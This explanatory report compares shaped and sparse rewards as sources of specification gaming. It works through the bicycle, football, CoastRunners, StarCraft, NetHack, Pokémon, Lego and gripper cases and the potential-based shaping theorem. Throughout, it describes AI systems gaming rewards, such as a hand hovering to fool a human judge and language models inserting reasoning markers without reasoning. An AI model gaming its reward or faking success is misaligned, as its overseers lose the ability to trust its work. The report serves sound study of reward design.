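# Elaborate reward shaping versus sparse rewards as a source of specification gaming

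## What are shaped and sparse rewards, and why might one be easier to game?

In reinforcement learning, reward shaping means adding extra rewards to a task so that a learning system finds a solution sooner. A sparse reward has no such additions, and the system typically receives it once, when the task has succeeded or failed. With either kind, the system can find a way to collect reward without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. This report uses the two terms interchangeably. Some researchers hold that elaborate, shaped rewards lead to more gaming than sparse ones do, and others hold the opposite. They disagree partly because different writers apply the words "sparse" and "dense" to different things.

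### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring a high numerical score. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested learning methods on a puzzle with a row of switches, each on or off, and a target pattern to match. The *state* is the current pattern, and an *action* flips one switch. The *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state, and training adjusts that rule. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, −1 as long as the pattern differs from the target and 0 once it matches. An *episode* is one attempt, from the first flip to the last.

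Training aims at the *return*, the total reward over an episode, and not at the next reward alone. Later rewards usually count for less, by a *discount* factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 and a row with two switches in the wrong position, a policy that flips those two in its first two steps has a return of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. A policy that never reaches the target gets −1 at every step, for a discounted return of −10. Training therefore favours the first policy.

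The same terms apply to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text written so far, an action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy as the model itself. The reward is typically zero until the response ends. Developers commonly set γ to 1, so that a correct answer earns the same reward regardless of length.

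In the switch puzzle, the reward matches the designers' goal, but elsewhere it rarely does. The *true objective* is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it, and the *proxy reward* is the number used in its place during training. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student copies homework to get the right answers. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the system learned to flip the block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward rather than the learning algorithm, which worked as it should. They add that a better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may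 find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

### Why designers add rewards

Four switches have only 16 possible patterns, so random flipping soon hits the right one, but forty switches have more than a trillion. An untrained system then gets −1 at every step of every episode, and it can't learn from a score that never varies. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that standard algorithms are bound to fail beyond 40 switches, and the one they tested, a deep Q-network, failed beyond 13. They say that methods that make a system explore more widely do not help, because there are too many states to explore.

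The standard remedy is a reward that measures how close the system has come to the goal. In the puzzle, it can be minus the squared distance between the pattern and the target, which equals minus the number of wrong switches, so every correct flip raises it by one. More often, designers keep the reward for the task itself, the *base reward*, and add a *shaping reward* to it. One alternative, the method *Hindsight Experience Replay* is named after, treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever pattern it reached. With this method, the same network solved rows of up to 50 switches on the original reward. But it needs a task with many possible goals, where practice on any one helps with the others.

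Language models have the same problem. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a *verifier* accepts or rejects each answer. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one question and computes for each an *advantage*: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes similar answers more likely. If all the answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and found 147 that it failed to solve in 64 tries. But *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard prompts that models suddenly learn to solve after many training steps without progress. Still, the chance of success falls quickly as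 solutions get longer. If a solution takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right four times in five, about one attempt in ninety succeeds.

So designers have good reason to reward progress, but the puzzle also shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a designer keeps the −1 per step, ends the episode when the pattern matches, and adds a bonus of 3 for every flip that moves a switch into its correct position, but forgets to subtract the bonus when a switch leaves that position. With two wrong switches and γ = 0.9, solving the puzzle earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. Flipping one switch back and forth forever earns 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on, or about 5.8 after discounting, so the best policy under the new reward never solves the puzzle.

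With a bonus of 2 instead of 3, solving again scores higher, at 1.9 to about 0.5. Both versions contain the loophole, but only the larger bonus makes it worth using. A boat in a racing game learned a loop of this sort. A construction called potential-based shaping prevents the problem.

### Three properties of a reward

The distinction between "shaped" and "sparse" rewards involves at least three properties, although the terms sound like opposite ends of a single scale from elaborate to simple.

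Rewards differ in how often they give feedback, how many terms they have, and how faithfully they measure the task. "Sparse" and "dense" literally describe how often feedback comes, but usage varies. The −1 in the switch puzzle arrives at every step, yet Andrychowicz and colleagues call that kind of reward sparse because it has the same value everywhere short of the goal. A *many-term reward* combines separately scored components, usually as a weighted sum. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention a cost function for stacking one brick on another that had five fairly complicated terms, each of which needed careful weighting. A reward is faithful to the extent that behaviour that scores higher also serves the true objective better. A designer can read the frequency of feedback and the number of terms off the formula, but not the faithfulness, and may learn of a gap between the reward and the objective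 only when a policy has found it.

The rewards used for reasoning models show that these properties don't always occur together. An *outcome reward* scores only the final answer or result. A *process reward* scores the intermediate steps of a solution, and *VeriGate* (2026) notes that the scorer is usually a trained model that makes its own errors, rather than a ground-truth check. A *rubric reward* comes from a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one.

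A reward based on a rubric can be sparse without being simple. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall, and gives each a weight. In the formula from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score is the total weight of the desired properties a response has and the undesired properties it avoids, divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the weights are 5 for an essential fact, 3 for an explanation, 1 for brevity and 2 for avoiding a common mistake. A short response that states the fact and avoids the mistake but explains nothing scores 8/11, or about 0.73. The model receives only that number, after the response is complete, so the reward is as sparse in time as a verdict of right or wrong, even though it has four terms and real rubrics can have more.

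A reward based on distance to the goal is the reverse case, since it gives feedback at every step but has only one term. How well it tracks real progress depends on the task. If the task is to flip switches into the right positions, having fewer wrong switches always means fewer flips remain. But if a wall stands between a robot and its target, the position closest to the target may be a dead end.

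| Reward | When feedback comes | Terms | Where it can part from the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match or no match (switch puzzle) | Only at success | One | Nowhere, in this puzzle |
| Distance to the goal | Every step | One | Obstacles and detours |
| Five-term cost for stacking bricks | Every step | Five | Any term, and the weights between them |
| Share of tests passed | Once, at the end, on a graded scale | One measure over many tests | Whatever the tests leave out |
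| Rubric | Once, at the end, on a graded scale | Many | Missing criteria and errors of the judge |
| Process reward | Every reasoning step | Often one scorer | Steps that only look correct to the scorer |

Rewarding a model for the share of tests it passes has caused particular confusion. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trained models to write code and compared full reward for passing every test, which it calls sparse, with credit in proportion to the tests passed, which it calls dense. Both rewards arrive after the program is finished, but only the second gives partial credit. A program that passes six tests out of ten then scores higher than one that passes two, so the model has something to learn from before its first complete success. Both rewards use the same tests, so they miss the same errors. In the textbook *Reinforcement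 Learning*, Bista (2026) notes that proportional credit is more informative but open to gaming if the tests are incomplete.

### The case that sparse rewards are harder to game

Yang and colleagues make the strongest version of the claim. They write that every shaping component designers add gives the policy a new surface to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack precisely because they offer "fewer degrees of freedom". The switch puzzle illustrates this. Under the original reward, only a match ends the run of −1s, so the only way to score well is the intended one. The bonus added a second source of reward that the system could collect without solving the puzzle. With five such terms, a policy could exploit any of them, and one is enough if it yields more reward than the task does.

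Yang and colleagues give a language-model example too, in which a reward for careful-looking steps may teach a model to insert transition words and logical markers without doing the reasoning they normally signal. They also credit sparse rewards with allowing unexpected strategies. AlphaGo, the Go program, found its famous Move 37 because its reward did not prescribe how to play.

Yang and colleagues argue from the structure of rewards and offer no experiment that counts loopholes. Their argument also conflates two of the properties above. The first half is about the number of terms and the second half is about sparseness, as if a reward that comes rarely must also have few parts. A rubric with twenty criteria gives a reward only once per response, but it has twenty parts that could be gamed. If the argument holds, it counts against the rubric but not against a dense reward with a single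 accurate term.

An extra term can also remove a weakness. The reward in the Lego case failed because it specified too little. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller specification would add terms requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A flipped block would not meet that specification. Whether a term adds or removes a weakness depends on what it measures, so the number of terms alone does not show how easily a reward can be gamed.

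Yang and colleagues concede that a sparse reward is coarse and that a model trained on one can end up "right for the wrong reasons", which they think harms both safety and explainability. For example, a solution in which two arithmetical errors cancel out earns the same full reward as a sound one. This counts as specification gaming if the designers want reasoning that will hold up on the next problem or that a person can check, but not if they want only the correct number. Yang and colleagues say dense signals can keep the intermediate steps in line with the goal, but require expert knowledge and careful annotation. They recommend developing reward shaping and protection against hacking together.

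Reference works published in the same year disagree on whether outcome or process rewards are easier to hack. A table in Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates outcome reward models "easier to hack" and process reward models "harder to hack". Bista writes that process rewards are "easier to hack if mis-specified". Surveys also disagree. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) finds that outcome reward models are the most resistant to hacking, and considers process reward models more prone to rewarding length and verbosity. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when only the outcome counts, shortcuts such as fabricated reasoning become indistinguishable from genuine reasoning.

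Much of this conflict arises because the sources have different scoring methods in mind. Roitman's outcome reward model is a trained network that estimates whether an answer is correct, and it can be fooled. Roitman separately discusses fixed rules that check the answer, and says that they reduce hacking substantially, though models can still exploit format tricks, edge cases and memorized tests. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* rates outcome models highly because it treats them as relying on ground-truth verification, which makes them similar to Roitman's fixed rules. *VeriGate* says explicitly that outcome rewards are difficult to hack when the verifier is trustworthy. Bista's warning is also conditional, since it concerns process rewards that are badly specified. The warning about fabricated reasoning is different, because even a perfect check of the final answer would not catch such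 reasoning.

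## How have added rewards been exploited in games and robotics?

Researchers reported problems with shaping rewards in the 1990s. The best-known cases come from simulated robots and computer games. In most of them, the designers rewarded a sign of progress, and the system found a way to collect that reward repeatedly without finishing the task.

### The bicycle and the footballer

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, set out to train a system to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the system for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function rewarded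 this behaviour.

A bicycle circling with a radius of 20 metres gets up to 40 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap, then moves the same distance away during the other half. It was rewarded for getting closer but not penalised for moving away, so it gained reward on every lap while ending up where it started.

In many retellings, the bicycle circles the goal instead of the starting point. This doesn't fit the reward, because a bicycle circling the goal stays at the same distance from it and would get no reward for approaching. In another version, from the lecture slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), the extra reward is for balancing. The bicycle may then go in circles because it can collect that reward indefinitely, while turning towards the goal risks a fall. This could well happen, but it would need a different fix. A penalty for driving away from the goal removes the net reward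 from Randløv and Alstrøm's circles, but in Parr's version the bicycle would still get its balancing reward on every lap. The designers would have to adjust the sizes of the two rewards, which Parr calls tricky in practice.

The other standard example from that decade is a robot footballer. Its designers wanted it to score goals, but an untrained player rarely scores, so they added a reward for touching the ball. The player learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it continually and never trying to score. The example is usually cited with *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), in which Ng, Harada and Russell traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to a common mathematical cause.

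A touch was surely worth less than a goal, but touches are easy and unlimited. Suppose a goal earns 100 and a touch earns 1. A player that touches the ball five times a second matches the value of a goal in twenty seconds, without the risk of losing the ball by shooting. If the designers cut the touch reward to 0.01, the player needs over half an hour to match a goal, which may be longer than the game. But a reward that small may also be too weak to guide early learning, which is why Parr describes the two rewards as hard to balance.

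Later work on robot football suggests that designers can sometimes leave out rewards of this kind for skills that the task already requires. *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained robots in simulation to play from their own camera images. The robots learned to search for the ball, scramble for it and block shots, although the reward had no term for finding the ball. This doesn't show that a reward for goals alone would have been enough.

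### Damage, score and novelty

The same kind of loop appeared in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which several learning agents each control one unit in a StarCraft II battle. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results in machine learning, includes an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers. The agents were meant to coordinate attacks and defeat the enemy army quickly, but they were rewarded for damage, measured as the hit points or shield points that enemy units lost. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate their shields over time, so the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again.

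Suppose an enemy unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. Killing it at once yields 150 points of damage and nothing afterwards. If the agents keep it alive, they can do another 50 points of damage every time its shield recharges, so after four recharges they have earned more from the shield alone than they would have from the kill. Damage measures progress well in an ordinary fight, because units that take enough of it die, but not when the agents avoid the kill.

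NetHack is a harder case for critics of dense rewards, because researchers had little alternative to using them. In this 1987 dungeon-exploration game, the player must reach the bottom of a randomly generated dungeon, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface, which is called Ascension. A program can easily detect Ascension, but it is so rare that a system rewarded only for achieving it would have nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends to a new level. In a public competition in 2021, many high-scoring agents "camped" on the early levels to kill monsters instead of going deeper. The score was a useful guide for beginners, since a player who can't kill a monster won't get far, but it also kept rising for players who had stopped making progress.

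Dharna and colleagues also describe an exploration reward that failed in the game Pokémon Red. Its designer, Peter Whidden, wanted the system to travel through the game world, where the game's own rewards may be tens of thousands of actions apart. At each step, the program compared a shrunken copy of the screen with the copies it had stored. If none was a close match, it gave the system a reward and stored the new copy. The system quickly left its starting room, but then stopped in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. The moving elements kept combining into new pictures, so standing there brought more reward than walking to the next town.

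Whidden had designed a reward that the system should have received only once for each place, but the animation triggered it repeatedly. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem, and the system began to explore the rest of the map. The fix changed a single number, and the reward still had only one term.

### The boat race

The most famous case is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for moving along the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect success in the race.

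The boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues present the boat race's targets as a badly designed shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to going in circles. Dharna and colleagues cite the same boat as an example of what happens when training uses "a simple reward function". People who distrust elaborate rewards and people who distrust simple ones can therefore both use the case.

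Both descriptions are partly right. The game's designers put the targets along the route, where they encourage a human player to follow it, and in that sense they work like a shaping reward. But the system earned nothing for finishing, so there was no base reward for the targets to add to. OpenAI also used a single number that the game already displayed, rather than building a formula with several parts. This was standard practice for training on video games at the time.

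The boat's reward came often, consisted of a single score, and measured the race poorly. The case therefore supports the view that frequent rewards can let an agent gain reward by repeating a loop, but not the view that rewards with many terms are more dangerous than rewards with few. Rewarding the boat only for crossing the finishing line would have removed the incentive to stay in the lagoon, though a boat that moves at random might seldom reach the line.

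Dharna and colleagues add that nobody could have found the flaw just by reading the reward function. The loop also required three reappearing targets close together and a lagoon where the boat could turn. On a track without the lagoon, they argue, the same reward would probably not have taught the boat to go in circles. OpenAI's own suggestions also involved more than the reward function. It suggested having the system imitate human players, since nearly all of them try to finish the course. It also suggested letting people judge some of the system's attempts, and thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough.

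### Why the loops pay

In each of these cases, the system found a way to collect reward repeatedly for something its designers expected to happen once, or no more often than progress required. They expected a cyclist to cover each stretch of road once on the way to a goal, a racing boat to pass each target once per lap, and an enemy unit to lose its shield once before dying. When the system behaves as expected, its total reward is a fair measure of its progress.

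The systems could collect the same reward repeatedly for different reasons. The bicycle undid its progress and then made it again. In CoastRunners and StarCraft II, the game restored whatever the system had used up. The footballer could keep touching the ball because it was still there after every touch. In Pokémon, the program rewarded the same place again because it didn't detect the repeat. Ng and colleagues' theorem identifies the added rewards that can't produce a net gain from going through a cycle of states, whatever the task.

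Klassen works through a small version of the bicycle problem. The bicycle starts at one end of a row of four positions. Each step along the row gives a reward of −1, and the last step, into the goal, gives 100. The designer then adds 3 to the reward for every step forward along the row. As with the faulty bonus in the switch puzzle, a step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can always earn more by making another round trip before it reaches the goal, however large the reward there is.

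Discounting changes the result, and by how much depends on γ:

| Discount factor γ | Going back and forth forever | Going straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 51 | about 103 |
| 0.999 | about 501 | about 106 |

With γ = 0.99, the best policy still rides to the goal and the designer may never notice the flaw, but with γ = 0.999 it never reaches the goal. Designers who want a system to pursue distant goals have to set γ close to 1, which also raises the value of a small gain that repeats forever. The same extra reward can therefore be harmless in a short task but fail in a long one.

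A sparse reward has an advantage here if success ends the episode, because the system can then collect the reward only once and has no loop to exploit. This advantage comes from ending the episode rather than from the rarity of the reward, since a rare reward that the system can earn repeatedly within one episode would still allow a slower loop.

A tutorial for Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, shows how to train a small wheeled robot to drive in a commanded direction. At first, the reward is the sum of a term for driving forward and a term for facing the right way. The tutorial compares this sum to a logical "or", because the robot can earn reward by driving forward in the wrong direction or by facing the right way without moving. The tutorial then multiplies the two terms instead, so the robot earns nothing if either is zero.

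Multiplying the terms can also reward the wrong behaviour. Driving in reverse makes the first term negative, and facing away from the commanded direction makes the second negative, so a robot that does both gets a positive product. It moves in the commanded direction, but backwards. The original sum would have penalized it for both. Neither fault involves a loop, and both would remain if the robot received its reward only once, at the end of a drive. They come from the way the terms combine, so a reward with one term can't have them.

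### When a reward for the result fails

Rewards aimed at the finished result have also been exploited, without the agent repeating an action. The Lego arm that flipped its block instead of stacking it earned reward for the height of the block's bottom face, but only while the arm was not touching the block. That condition ruled out the simplest trick, holding the block in the air, but flipping the block was still much easier than stacking it.

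Krakovna and colleagues use the case to argue that the final outcome can be hard to specify even without shaping. A sparse reward would not have helped. If the designers had given a single reward at the end for a bottom face above a certain height, flipping the block would still have earned it.

The case is still imperfect evidence about sparse rewards, because height is a graded measure rather than a success-or-failure signal. It also comes from a project that used heavy reward shaping. Popov and colleagues (2017) trained the robot to stack bricks with a five-term cost function, which Andrychowicz and colleagues cited as an example of laborious reward design. The flipped block does show that one mistaken measurement is enough to allow specification gaming, however the rest of the reward is designed.

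In a 2017 experiment, researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object without writing a formula for success. At intervals, a person watched two short clips of the hand and chose the one that came closer to the goal, and the system learned its reward from those choices. The person saw the scene from only one camera angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

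Asking a person whether the robot has succeeded is about the simplest reward a designer can use, with no separate terms to weigh against one another and no list of intermediate steps. It failed with the gripper because the person couldn't see the scene well enough to judge correctly. The fix was to give the person a better view, rather than to change the reward formula as with the bicycle.

The two kinds of failure also differ in how easy they are to discover. Anyone who watches the boat for a minute can tell that it isn't racing, and a count of finished races would stay at zero however high the score climbed. The hovering hand was harder to catch because it looked like a success to the person whose judgement defined success. Someone had to look from another angle, or notice that the view lacked depth, to discover the problem.

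Some failures have little to do with the shape of the reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting errors in the simulated physics. In the StarCraft benchmark, after the designers closed the shield loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator. These tricks would also have earned a sparse reward for covering the distance or winning the battle.

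### What a collection of anecdotes cannot show

Most of these examples involve shaped rewards, but that does not establish that shaped rewards are more dangerous than sparse ones. Dharna and colleagues write that shaping rewards are "particularly vulnerable" to exploitation, soundly reasoning that an extra reward can change which behaviour is best. This explains how such failures can happen, but not how often they do.

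Collections of anecdotes can't show how often added rewards are exploited, because they contain only remarkable cases. Krakovna started a public list of specification gaming in April 2018 with 30 examples. People submitted more through a form, she kept those that were clearly hacks and not just poor solutions, and two years later the list had about 60. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, which draw on the work of more than 100 researchers. The anecdotes include triumphs such as AlphaGo's Move 37, but Dharna and colleagues were also looking for surprises. People don't report ordinary successes, such as a robot that learned to walk because a sensible extra reward guided it.

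*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of reward design for a running humanoid robot, reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping rewards, which carry no mathematical guarantee against changing the best policy. According to Parr's slides, however, "everybody" changed how they do shaping after Ng and colleagues published their theorem. If the robotics study is right, many rewards that could have failed as the bicycle's did either worked or did not fail badly enough to matter.

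A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the comparison. Suppose gaming occurred in 10 of 1,000 projects that used shaped rewards and 2 of 50 that used sparse rewards. A complete list of failures would contain five times as many shaped cases as sparse ones, even though the rate of gaming would be 1 percent for shaped rewards and 4 percent for sparse ones. No one has collected the real figures, and they could just as easily show a higher rate for shaped rewards.

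Collections of examples are also biased towards failures that are easy to notice. Most of the classic examples, like the looping boat, make entertaining videos. A false success like the gripper's is included only if somebody realizes it is false. Details also change in retelling, as the bicycle's history shows. To address this, Dharna and colleagues went back to the people involved, who supplied 16 of their 26 accounts first-hand. Such accounts can establish what the reward was and what the system did with it, but not how many similar projects went well.

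The collections also leave out the usual failure of sparse rewards, in which the system learns nothing. If researchers had trained the NetHack agents on Ascension alone, the agents would not have camped on the early levels to collect score, because score would have earned them no reward. But they would not have learned to play the game either. Such a reward produces no specification gaming, because a policy has to earn some reward before it can exploit anything.

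## Which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A designer who can't train a system on a sparse reward alone needs an added reward that guides the system without giving it something better to do than the task. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one family of added rewards, which they called potential-based, meets this condition for any task. The designer gives every state a score, its *potential*, and adds the discounted change in that score to the base reward at each step. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back cancels it.

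### A corridor with two kinds of bonus

In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, a bonus of 3 for every step forward could make going back and forth earn more reward than reaching the goal. We can treat that row of positions as a corridor with cells 0 to 3 and the goal in cell 4, where the episode ends. Each step still subtracts 1 from the reward. This now includes the last step, which also earns the bonus, so its reward is −1 + 3 + 100 = 102.

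From cell 0, the system can head for the goal or step back and forth between cells 0 and 1:

straight to the goal = 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 102γ³

back and forth forever = 2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + … = (2 − γ) / (1 − γ²)

As before, heading for the goal is worth more at γ = 0.99, and looping is worth more at γ = 0.999.

Now suppose the designer replaces the bonus with a potential-based one. Researchers write Φ (phi) for the potential, s for the state that the system leaves and s′ for the state it enters. The added reward F is:

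F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential of each cell be three times its number, and let the goal have a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, the steps earn the following:

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Added reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.97 | 1.97 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.94 | 1.94 |
| 2 to 3 | 6 | 9 | 2.91 | 1.91 |
| 3 to goal | 9 | 0 | −9 | 90 |
| 1 back to 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −4 |

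A step from cell 0 to cell 1 still earns a bonus of 2.97, but the step back now carries a penalty of 3. Because the step back comes one step later, discounting reduces that penalty to 2.97, which cancels the bonus. The system is left with the usual per-step penalties, as if there had been no bonus.

The system receives a penalty of 9 for entering the goal, even though the designer wants it to go there, because the penalty cancels the bonuses it collected on the way. After discounting, the three earlier bonuses total 8.73 and the penalty is also 8.73, so the added reward over the whole trip is zero. The bonuses still help with learning because they come early. The system gets a signal in favour of moving forward after one step, instead of having to reach the goal by chance first.

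| Reward | γ | Straight to the goal | Back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | 0.99 | 93.1 | −100 |
| Base reward only | 0.999 | 95.7 | −1,000 |
| With 3 per step forward | 0.99 | 104.9 | 50.8 |
| With 3 per step forward | 0.999 | 107.7 | 500.8 |
| With potential-based bonus | 0.99 | 93.1 | −100 |
| With potential-based bonus | 0.999 | 95.7 | −1,000 |

The returns match those of the base reward because cell 0 has a potential of 0. If the system starts in cell 2, which has a potential of 6, shaping lowers the value of heading for the goal from 97 to 91 and the value of looping forever from −100 to −106. Both fall by 6, so the choice between them stays the same.

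### Why the added rewards cancel

The proof works for any task and any potential. Suppose the system passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its added rewards, each with its discount, are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears with a plus sign when the system arrives there and with a minus sign when it leaves, and the two terms cancel. The same happens for every later state except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only two terms remain:

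−Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T)

If the task never ends, the second term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits. If the episode ends, the designer can remove the term by giving the final state a potential of zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the system started.

When chance affects the outcome, a policy's value is an average over many possible paths. All the paths from the same state s shift by the same amount, so the average does too:

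value with shaping = value without shaping − Φ(s)

This holds for every policy, good or bad, so shaping doesn't change how policies rank. Klassen points out that a policy that is nearly the best with shaping is therefore also nearly the best without it. If it falls 2 points short of the best policy with shaping, it falls 2 points short without it. This is useful in practice because training often ends close to the best policy rather than exactly on it.

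The theorem also applies to rewards with many terms. If a designer adds several potential-based terms, their sum is also potential-based, and its potential is the sum of the separate potentials. Adding more of these terms therefore creates no new loophole, even if every term gives feedback at every step.

A system can still collect added reward by going in circles. Suppose the designer lowers the potential of every cell except the goal by 12, so that cell 0 has −12 and cell 1 has −9. Each round trip between them earns about 0.24 in added reward, and an endless loop earns 12 in total after discounting. But heading straight for the goal also earns 12, as does every other policy that starts in cell 0. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a loop may contain positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its return relative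 to the others by looping.

*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) states explicitly that the added rewards cancel only if the shaping formula uses the same γ as training. If a designer leaves γ out and adds 3 for a step forward and −3 for a step back, the two don't quite cancel, because the penalty always comes one step after the bonus and is discounted more. At γ = 0.99, an endless loop between cells 0 and 1 would add about 1.5 in reward. This is far too little to matter in the corridor, but the guarantee no longer holds in general.

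### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, even one that doesn't help the system learn. Klassen's slides suggest using an estimate of how much return the best policy could still get from each state. If the estimate were perfect, the shaped value of every state under the best policy would be zero, and the system would only have to find the action that loses no return.

One example in the slides is a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. A system trying to reach the goal therefore makes about 0.8 cells of progress per step. From eight cells away it needs about ten steps, so a reasonable potential there is −10.

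A similar method works for milestones. In another grid, the system has to collect four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. Its potential depends on n, the number of flags collected so far, and t, an estimate of how many steps the whole route takes:

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with every flag. The system gets a bonus for each flag, much as the boat in CoastRunners got points for each target. But the state records which flags the system already has, so it can't earn the bonus for the same flag twice.

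### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of shaping reward makes a worse policy look best in at least one environment, though not necessarily in all. Their abstract states that other changes to the reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. The only other change they allow is a positive linear transformation, such as doubling every reward.

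Shaping rewards that are not potential-based can still be harmless in some environments. The original bonus of 3 in the corridor is not potential-based, yet with γ = 0.99 the best policy still went to the goal. If the corridor had one-way doors, so that the system could only step forward or wait, the same bonus would be harmless at any γ. The converse means only that a designer has to check such a bonus against the particular environment, because its form doesn't guarantee that it is harmless. This is consistent with the success of many robotics projects that used direct shaping rewards, as noted in the previous section.

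*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines which changes to a reward are harmless in a given environment. Suppose an action leads to a left-hand or a right-hand room with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward for entering the left room and subtracting 1 for entering the right one leaves the action's average reward unchanged, so no policy gains or loses. But if the odds were 60 to 40 in favour of the left room, the action would gain 0.2 on average, and the agent might prefer it to a better action.

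According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had published a version of the main result in 1975, and the converse by Ng and colleagues relied on an assumption about how states lead to one another, which Jenner and colleagues weakened in 2022.

Researchers have also found ways to make some unsafe bonuses safe. Exploration bonuses, such as the one for new screens in Pokémon Red, usually aren't potential-based, but *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert them into a potential-based form. As Bahrpeyma describes the method, the system receives its bonuses as usual during an episode, and the last step subtracts the total it could expect to collect. In two small test environments, this kept the system from settling on a worse policy and could also speed up training.

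The guarantee requires, among other conditions, that the bonus at each step not depend on later actions. Another method from the same group drops that condition and corrects the bonus at each step with the system's own value estimates. According to Bahrpeyma, it kept the benefit of exploration bonuses in the difficult game Montezuma's Revenge, where the earlier corrections did no better than training without a bonus.

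### Shaping as a first guess

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a *Q-value* for each action in each state, an estimate of the return that will follow from taking that action. Training starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding each state's potential to its initial Q-values and training on the base reward alone.

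For example, suppose two learners step from cell 1 to cell 2 of the corridor, and each correction moves an estimate halfway to its new target. The first receives the shaping reward, and its Q-values all start at 0. The step gives it a total reward of 1.94, so its estimate for stepping forward rises from 0 to 0.97. The second receives no shaping reward, but its Q-values start at 3 in cell 1 and 6 in cell 2. The step gives it a reward of −1, so its new target is −1 + 0.99 × 6 = 4.94, and its estimate also rises by 0.97, from 3 to 3.97.

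Both learners corrected their estimates by 0.97, so the estimates are still 3 apart. The gap is the same for every other action in cell 1, so the two learners rank the actions identically. They will behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as nearly all common methods do.

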